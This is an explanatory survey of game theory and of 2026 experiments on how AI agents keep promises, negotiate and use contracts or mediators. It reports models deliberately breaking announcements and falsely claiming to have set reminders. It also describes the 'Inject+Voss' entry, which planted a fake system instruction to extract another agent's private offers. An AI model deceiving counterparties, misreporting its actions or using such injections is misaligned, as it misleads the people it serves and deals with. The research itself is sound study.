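# Strategic capacities that future AI agents may have and current models lack

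## Promises, commitments and the five capacities in question

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Today, it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. Two agents acting for different people may have to bargain over a price, a delivery date or a share of some computing resource. The outcome depends on what each side wants and what moves are available. For example, it can change if the agents can sign an enforceable contract or read each other's private instructions, rather than only send messages.

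A strategic capacity is a kind of move an agent can make, such as binding itself or checking another agent. Most experiments on bargaining between AI models allow only talk. Future agents may have at least five further capacities: making commitments that others believe, inspecting one another's workings, rewriting themselves, remembering past dealings reliably and forming coalitions that hold. Economists have studied the counterparts of several of these among people, firms and states since the 1950s, and two small games illustrate most of what they learned.

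### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, which uses the same four numbers in a version with playing cards, notes that the argument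 still holds if a player reveals their card in advance.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) defines as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others'. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it, since it only requires that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

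In the other game, two players divide a pie of 100 by naming their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player receives what they asked for; if they add up to more, both receive nothing. The difficulty is that the game has too many equilibria. A 50–50 split is one, and so are 70–30 and 99–1, since a player who asked for more would leave both with nothing and a player who asked for less would receive less. Both players demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, because no reply to a demand of 100 earns anything. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): both sides would rather accept any point in the range than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither can work out where to stop by reasoning about the situation.

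In a narrower version of this bargaining, each player may demand only 60 or 40, and nothing marks out either player as the natural winner. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands 60 with some probability *p*. Demanding 40 always earns 40. Demanding 60 earns 60 if the other player demands 40 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 60(1 − *p*). These payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/3, so bargaining fails because both players demand 60 with probability 1/9, or about 11% of the time. If the permitted demands are 70 and 30, *p* is 4/7 and bargaining fails about 33% of the time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise concludes, from a game in which two countries decide whether to mobilise over territory, that improving the loser's payoff or limiting the winner's gain lowers the risk of war.

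### What talk can do

Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind no one and do not change the payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues, against two popular views, that such messages can be informative even though lying is also free, and that being able to talk does not guarantee an efficient outcome. In its example, an employer must place a job applicant in a demanding job or an easy one. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one miserable in the demanding job, the applicant has no reason to lie and the employer can simply ask. If everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from the answer.

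Most cases lie somewhere between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes them. A sender knows some number, a receiver acts on the sender's report, and the sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were a little higher than it is. Coarse reports can be credible in this situation, but precise ones can't, because if the receiver discounts every claim by a fixed amount, the sender adds that amount back. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the sender wants an action 0.1 above it, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Then, in one equilibrium, the sender says only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it). A sender at exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4. "Low" produces 0.15 and "high" produces 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so no sender on either side of the cutoff gains by switching. With a bias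 of 0.1, no equilibrium allows finer reports than these, and once the bias reaches 0.25, no equilibrium allows informative reports.

Every such game also has an equilibrium in which listeners treat all messages as noise. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for speakers who share a language and have no reason to lie. In a game of pure conflict, though, it is the only kind of equilibrium, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

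Promises are statements about intentions, and such statements have to pass two tests. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to carry it out. When two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants, talk passes both tests and solves their problem completely. One of them would say "I'm off to the second one" only if it were true, and once the other believes it and will go there, the speaker wants to go there too.

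"I will cooperate", said before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, fails both tests. Whatever the speaker intends to do, they want the listener to cooperate, since that raises the speaker's payoff from 1 to 5 if the speaker defects and from 0 to 3 if the speaker cooperates. Even if the listener believes the promise, the speaker does better by defecting. A listener who believes it also does better by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3. Messages don't change the payoffs, so cooperation is not part of any equilibrium. However, Farrell and Rabin mention experiments in which people playing for moderate stakes behaved as if mutual cooperation had a value of its own, which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, where talk is useful.

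Passing only one of the tests may not be enough either. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, made the point with a game that Farrell and Rabin retell as a hunt. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 each, and two who both go after rabbits get 7 each. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, so a promise to hunt stag is self-committing. But a hunter who privately plans on rabbits also gains, from 7 to 8, by sending the other after the stag. Hunters would make the same promise whichever animal they planned to hunt, so on Aumann's argument it carries no information. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get both hunters to choose stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, tested the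 question on human subjects. Their results favour Aumann, since agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred the other to make one particular choice.

Talk only partly solves the problem of dividing a pie. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) analysed firms that each want to be the one to enter a market with room for one, and extended the reasoning to bargaining. Announcing plans beforehand helps the parties avoid some collisions, but it cannot prevent them all if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin report that, given enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, roughly by giving up and saying "you choose". In the pie game, that minimum is zero because each player gets nothing in the other's favourite equilibrium.

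### The advantage of losing options

Schelling found that when talk isn't enough, a bargainer can gain by having fewer options. In the pie game, a player who irrevocably commits to demanding 80, and lets the other player see this, leaves the other a choice between 20 and nothing. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled getting the idea as a graduate student from reviews of a book on game theory, and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

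The 1956 essay illustrates it with a house sale. A buyer who values the house at $20,000 wants to pay $16,000, but insisting on that price achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer really would refuse it. A commitment in this sense is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options. It need not be absolute, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions.

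Making a commitment does not ensure that the other side believes it. A buyer who keeps the bet secret gains nothing from it, because the seller sees an ordinary haggler and may hold out for $19,000. The buyer must then walk away from a house that was worth the price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, defines commitment and credibility separately. An actor commits by making itself unable to renege, or worse off if it does, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. That belief needs good grounds to last, and Schelling noted that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet.

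Commitments can support threats as well as demands. A threat to do something mutually harmful isn't credible if the threatener would have no reason to carry it out afterwards, so the threatener needs some way to be bound to it. Both sides can use this tactic. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller bargain face to face, the first to say them wins. If they bargain by letter, both may sign binding commitments to different prices before either letter arrives, and then no sale is possible. This risk underlies the commitment race, in which each side gains by committing first and both may lock in incompatible demands.

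A promise is also a commitment, made to reassure the other party. Schelling's example is a corporation's "right" to be sued, without which it would find it hard to borrow money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, a commitment to cooperate is useful only if it is conditional. If one player is bound to cooperate whatever happens, the other can defect and get 5, leaving the first with 0. If the first player is instead bound to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is in its own interest. A conditional commitment depends on what the other side does or has committed to, so the player making it needs some way to find that out.

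### Five capacities

*Credible commitment* is the capacity to remove or penalise some of one's own later options in a way that gives the other side good reason to expect follow-through. An agent might put down a deposit that it loses if it doesn't follow through, or irrevocably hand a decision over to software. The capacity is useful for both promises and extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that ransomware becomes more effective if the criminal can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment.

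*Mutual inspection* is agents' ability to examine one another's code, weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or inner workings before deciding how to act. People cannot examine each other's brains in this way. In the theory's purest case, programs read each other's code and each chooses its move based on what it finds.

*Self-modification* is the capacity to change one's own code, weights or goals, or to build a successor (a later system that an agent creates or turns itself into). An agent could use it to make itself easier for others to understand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced systems might come to trust one another, raises this possibility but notes that the agent might first secretly change something in its surroundings, which an inspection of the agent alone would miss.

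*Persistent memory* is the capacity to keep a reliable record of past dealings and attach it to the right party. It can help agents enforce agreements without a court, since many agreements hold, as Schelling remarked, only because cheating today would forfeit valuable agreements later. The record is of little use if a cheat can return under a new name, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends unique identifiers for agents.

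*Reliable coalitions* are groups of agents that can act together and keep members from leaving when an outsider offers one of them a better deal. Members might make a contract, merge their goals into one, or rely on chains of trust. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of two agents that cannot judge each other's honesty, so they deal through a third agent that each has its own reasons to trust.

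### The question of transfer

Transfer is the degree to which a finding about today's models also holds for later, more capable agents. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game of territorial conquest with private negotiations. No rule enforced agreements, and the only penalty for treachery was how the other players reacted. The models kept about 70% of their agreements and sent at least one deceptive message in about 20% of their negotiations. Those figures could reflect dispositions that the models would carry into any setting, or they could reflect this particular setting, where nothing made promises binding. To predict how future agents will treat one another, researchers have to ask which results of this kind would transfer to agents with the five capacities, which depend on the absence of those capacities, and what experiment could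 distinguish the two.

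## How current models bargain when they can only talk

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, theory predicts that a promise to cooperate changes nothing. Language models may not follow this prediction, because they learned from text by people, who sometimes keep promises that go against their own interests, and because developers then trained them to be helpful and agreeable. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often models do what they said they would. Others had models negotiate prices and contracts.

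### Promises that the experimenters assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six standard games for three to five players. Each model received the rules, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and a summary of the other players' announcements, then chose its action in private. The models were prompted to maximise their own outcomes and faced no penalty for breaking an announcement.

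On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%. The other seven models fell between 54% and 67%. Group size made almost no difference.

However, the experimenters chose these promises for the models. They generated every possible combination of announcements and assigned them, so that all nine models would face the same temptations. As a result, many were promises that no sensible player would make. In the fishing game, three players each catch up to five fish, and if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In one scenario, the other two players have announced four fish each, and the model has been assigned an announcement of two. If all three keep their promises, the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives, but the model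 is counted as having broken its promise.

We can also work out how often an agent would break its promises if it ignored them. In the public goods game, each player starts with five tokens and may put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three or more players, a token in the pool returns at most half a token to its owner, so a player always does best by contributing nothing. Announcements range from zero to five, so an agent that never contributes breaks five promises in six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke 83% of their promises at every group size. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. An agent that always does so breaks half its promises, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke exactly half. These models seem to have chosen the action with the highest payoff as if there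 had been no announcement.

The models broke promises in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of cases where they could gain at the group's expense. The gap may be due as much to the games as to any reluctance to harm the group, because the opportunities to gain at the group's expense came mostly from the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-5 took essentially every such opportunity in those two games.

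*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also reports how another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. About half never mentioned the announcement, and a further 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. The paper concludes that most of the models break promises without saying so, but its counts support this for only four of the nine: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the departure about 70% of the time, and in one case it noted that the rules had no way to enforce announcements. The models had not made the promises themselves, and the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so their silence is weak evidence about what they took into account.

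### Promises that the models chose

The researchers expected that models which break promises assigned to them would probably break their own too. In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team let the models choose what to announce. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action in turn, read all the announcements and then acted. It then learned what everyone had done and gave each other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short note, which it read before planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 trials of each set-up.

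The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (the expensive dish always pays best) | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (going pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing (too large a catch destroys the lake) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
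| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must give up a gain, or all lose) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods (contributing nothing always pays best) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Each model's rate of honesty varies between games, so a forecaster can't apply the rate from one game to another. Rates measured with assigned promises also may not apply when models choose their own. In the weakest-link game, GPT-5 broke 83% of the promises it was assigned, while GPT-5.2 broke only 15% of the promises it chose. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the second experiment had repeated rounds, but an agent that chooses its own promise can choose one it intends to keep.

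The weakest-link game also gives players little reason to lie, because someone who plans to make little effort gains nothing when the others work harder. Claude agents announced and made the maximum effort in every round, and earned the highest possible shared payoff of 5. GPT-5.2 agents did what they announced about 85% of the time, but they did not reach the maximum-effort equilibrium and earned only 0.62 on average.

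Across the 18 groups in the table, about four in five broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 had planned nearly all of its broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but only 4.5% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The procedure may explain part of this pattern. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ, and later prompts showed the agent its own plan. The researchers also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

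Agents don't always hurt anyone when they break an announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, which left each with a payoff of 2. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99, almost the full cooperative payoff of 3. The study classifies both as deception.

The agents also became more honest over time, but not always more cooperative. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, about 90% of first-round announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were false. By the fourth round, the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to 4. They ordered it in every round, so nobody's payoff improved. In the public goods game, broken announcements fell from nearly all to under 10% among both Claude agents and GPT-5.2 agents. Claude's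 payoffs rose from 5 to 6.07, but GPT-5.2's settled at about 5, which is what players earn when nobody contributes.

In some mixed groups, one model earned much less than the others. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, against 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, against 2.62. *When Agents Lie* attributes these gaps to conflicting conventions: Llama treats announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when the others promise to, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding.

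The all-Llama groups fit that explanation poorly, because each agent read four announcements of expensive dishes, gave the others trust scores close to 1 and still ordered the cheap dish. A simple tendency to order the cheap dish would produce similar losses in mixed groups. The disadvantage also depended on how many agents of each model were in the group. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The payoff gaps show that a model's results depend heavily on its partners, but the evidence that models interpret announcements differently is weaker.

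### What a message does to repeated play

Both of those experiments gave every agent an announcement, so neither shows what happens without one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compared pairs of agents that played in silence with pairs that played after exchanging one-sentence messages. Each pair played ten rounds of one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, six descriptions of the situation (such as a business or a diplomatic one) and 19,200 pairs in total.

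The study measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, they switched significantly less often in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and more often in five. In all five, the description involved friends or teams.

The effect of messages on switching varied widely between models. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, which accounted for most of the average reduction, because both models alternated almost mechanically without messages. About 92% of the silent Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in a game where one action is always better. A tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce this pattern. Gemma and Falcon didn't alternate in this way, and their switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

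To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers replayed recorded games and swapped the latest message for other text. In Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. In Falcon, filler worked as well as the real message. So some of the apparent effect of communication comes from having any extra text in the prompt. In all four models, the effect of a cooperative or selfish message also depended on what the partner had just done.

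Besides making play steadier, messages increased mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 points, depending on the game, and raised average payoffs in all four games. These results are consistent with the theory of cheap talk, because the agents met repeatedly without knowing when the game would end, and repetition alone can support cooperation. Steadiness here means repeating an action rather than keeping a promise, so an agent that promised to cooperate and defected ten times in a row would count as perfectly steady.

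### Promises that an agent cannot keep

In all these games, an agent that breaks its word could have kept it. Outside games, a promise may fail because the agent's software can't carry it out. An assistant that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such promises to users. The title uses "commitment" in its everyday sense, since these promises don't remove any of the agent's options.

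The researchers sent 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar services to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no description of what the software could do, they failed in 45.9% of responses. They promised something impossible in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. They were most likely to make impossible promises when users asked them to remember something for next time.

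With only basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator, the assistant's failure rate was 32.8%. Adding a scheduler lowered it to 14.8%, adding memory that lasts between sessions lowered it to 28.8%, and adding a way to pass tasks to human staff lowered it to 23.7%. Some failures remained because the models promised reminders but never called the tool to set them. Telling a model in plain words what its software could and couldn't do cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler.

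The headline failure rate depends partly on the researchers' choice of requests, about half of which they wrote from templates. Requests from a collection of real voice commands produced failures about a quarter of the time. An automated grader also flagged some replies that human readers accepted. Removing all the replies of this kind leaves a rate of at least 31.5% for the version without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of responses in that version, though it was also the grader. It usually said that it could not do what the user asked.

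A promise that an agent cannot keep is worthless to a bargaining partner, however strong the agent's incentives to keep it. To judge whether a model can deliver something later, the partner would need to know about the model's scheduler, memory and permissions, none of which appear in the conversation.

### Negotiating a deal

In the promise games, agents chose from a short list of actions. Negotiation adds offers, arguments and private information. The largest test so far is a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators and the organisers matched the resulting agents against one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first reported about 120,000 negotiations from 253 entrants. The 2026 version in the journal PNAS covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

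The final round had three exercises. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a candidate, covered several issues, and both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. Either agent could walk away. The organisers scored agents on the value they won for themselves, the total value of the deal, the impression they left on the other side and the number of turns they took.

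Agents instructed to be warm, meaning friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, reached agreement more often in both kinds of exercise. In the multi-issue negotiations, they also earned more points overall, because fewer of their negotiations ended in walkouts. But among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

MIT Sloan describes two entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and it claimed little value. Schelling's buyer, who binds himself to a low price, depends on a seller who prefers a poor deal to none, but the agents facing this entry often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

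The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that wouldn't work on a person. It sent the other agent a fake system instruction that told it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answer "will not be visible to me". Agents that complied revealed their private limits.

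Every agent in the 2025 report ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so these results compare instructions rather than models. The organisers did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The impressions agents reported did correlate moderately with those of human negotiators (0.54), so they may be some guide to how people would respond.

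Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have with evenly matched ones. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The $500 limit was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the purchase process enforced it.

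Some of today's bargaining behaviour appears to come from training models to be pleasant assistants. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after a little resistance and might reveal a user's private information without being asked. The Microsoft researchers then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, rewarding it for good outcomes. When the model acted as a buyer, the share of its opening offers that were below its target price rose from 3% to 78% after training. One version scored an average of 0.627 across the six tasks, compared with 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2.

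Training the small model on one task helped mainly on tasks with a similar structure, so it did not become better at bargaining in general. Still, a modest amount of training was enough to make it hold firm where it had conceded easily before. The ease with which current agents concede therefore reflects how their developers trained them, and a developer who wanted tougher agents could train them without waiting for a more capable model.

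### What the experiments hold fixed

The four experiments in which agents deal with one another differ in many ways, but they allow a narrow range of moves.

| Experiment | What follows a broken promise | What an agent knows about the others | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Nothing beyond the payoffs | Their announcements | Nothing, as there is one round |
| *When Agents Lie* | Lower trust from the others | Announcements, past actions and payoffs | A trust score and short note on each player, for ten rounds |
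| Lorè and colleagues | Whatever the partner does next | One-sentence messages and past actions | The current game, up to ten rounds |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The exercise ends at the deal, so nobody can break it | Messages | The current negotiation |

Neither the promise games nor the negotiation competition lets an agent decide whether to bind itself, either unconditionally or on condition that the other side does the same. Announcements in the promise games are not binding, while the final agreement in the negotiation competition is binding in effect, because the organisers score its terms as if both sides had carried them out.

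Agents cannot read one another's instructions, code or weights, so they judge one another by what they say and, in repeated games, by what they have done. In *When Agents Lie*, the researchers could read every private plan, but the other players could not. The trick used by "Inject+Voss" extracted private information, but the other agent could have answered falsely, and the sender could not check the answer.

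No agent changes its own weights or builds a successor during play. In the Microsoft experiment, the researchers changed a model's weights, but they did so before the negotiations they scored. The agent could not use the change as a bargaining move, for example by offering to become more cooperative if its partner did the same.

Records last at most ten rounds, and each new trial starts without a history. An agent that cheats therefore loses at most a few rounds of goodwill, and it never meets a new partner who knows about its past.

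None of the four experiments involves lasting coalitions. Three use pairs of agents or a single agent facing a list of announcements. The fourth, *When Agents Lie*, has groups of five, but all announcements are public, so members can't make private side deals. They can punish someone who leaves the group only by changing their own play in the next round.

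## Binding agreements, contracts and mediators

The promise games gave agents no way to bind themselves. Several external devices can bind an agent without anyone examining how the agent works. It can leave a deposit with a third party and lose the money if it defaults. It can sign a contract under which the players pay one another according to what each does, which changes the payoffs of the game. It can hand its move to a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan in acting for the players who delegate to it. It can deploy a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and that even its creator cannot alter afterwards. It can also set up some other automatic device, and Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give the example of the letters of last resort, in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders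 what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government.

### How a penalty changes the Prisoner's Dilemma

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If both players sign a contract that fines anyone who does this 2.5, defecting on a cooperator yields 2.5 and cooperating yields 3, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Any fine above 2 has this effect. A fine of 1.5 would leave the defector with 3.5, and the players would still defect.

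If a third party keeps the fine, mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because the contract imposes no fine when both defect. It helps to pay the fine to the victim instead:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Row defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the other player defects, a player now gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. A deposit of 2.5 from each player produces the same payoffs, and nobody has to collect a fine from a defector who refuses to pay.

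A mediator can support cooperation without making payments. Suppose its published plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 3 and defecting directly yields only 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the two choices yield the same payoff, so delegating is never worse than defecting. But both players defecting without the mediator is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by delegating alone.

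### What models do with enforceable agreements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether models can use such devices. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model played itself and every other model in four dilemmas, with instructions to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

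The dilemmas included a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns $2 more than that price, and the other earns $2 less than it. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but if one drops to $4, that seller earns $6. The same reasoning leads both down to $2.

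Without a mechanism, the five newer versions defected in nearly every case. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed nothing in about 80% of cases.

The researchers then added repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts to the games. With repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, each player met new partners and saw a record of their past play, which in a fuller version also included the games of those partners' earlier partners. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a set of payments, the models voted, and they played the game with the winning proposal in force. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

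In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each support, in equilibrium, any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. So can repetition and the fuller form of reputation, provided that another round is likely enough. But the bad equilibria remain, so the mechanisms make cooperation rational without guaranteeing that the models will reach it. Everyone can still defect throughout and reject every contract,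 and no player gains by changing course alone.

When models could propose contracts in the public goods game, 94% of their proposals left each player with nothing to lose by cooperating, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder. Claude proposed such contracts 83% of the time, and the other models did so between 50% and 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the models could vote for it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

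Mediation did worse on average mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

A high average under contracts also doesn't show that every player did well, because a contract can move points from one player to another. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting.

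Reputation worked poorly partly because the models did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also did better with shorter records.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models score best. All six models begin with equal shares of the population, and the better-scoring ones gain share over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative models and lowers payoffs further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that cooperate badly, and cooperation becomes almost universal. The result depends on whether defecting raises a model's payoff, which answers a common worry that competition must favour defectors. But the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models, none of which learns, so the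 result does not cover a model trained to write one-sided contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave such purpose-built agents to future work.

In *CoopEval*, software applied the winning contract exactly as written. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker intervention, which was to add a paragraph describing a mechanism to the prompt. The benchmark contains 1,535 short stories about high-stakes choices, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and each story is structured as one of six simple games. Across the six models in this part of the study, 62% of outcomes were best for the group when no mechanism was described. Describing a contract raised this share by only 3 percentage points, while describing a mediator raised it by 31.

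Contracts made outcomes much worse in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is for both to go straight. Without a mechanism, both went straight 6% of the time. This rose to 26% when the prompt described an exchange of messages and to 38% when it described a binding contract. Models often went straight when told that the other party would swerve, which is the best reply. A real contract to swerve would have prevented this, but in the experiment each model remained free to choose. Many models seem to have expected the other side to keep its promise without treating their own as binding.

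The large gain from a mediator also needs careful interpretation. This mediator only recommended an action privately to each player, whereas the one in *CoopEval* acted for them. Good recommendations can help players who want to coordinate. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends, so any gain there must come from the models' willingness to take advice, which an agent trained to bargain harder might ignore.

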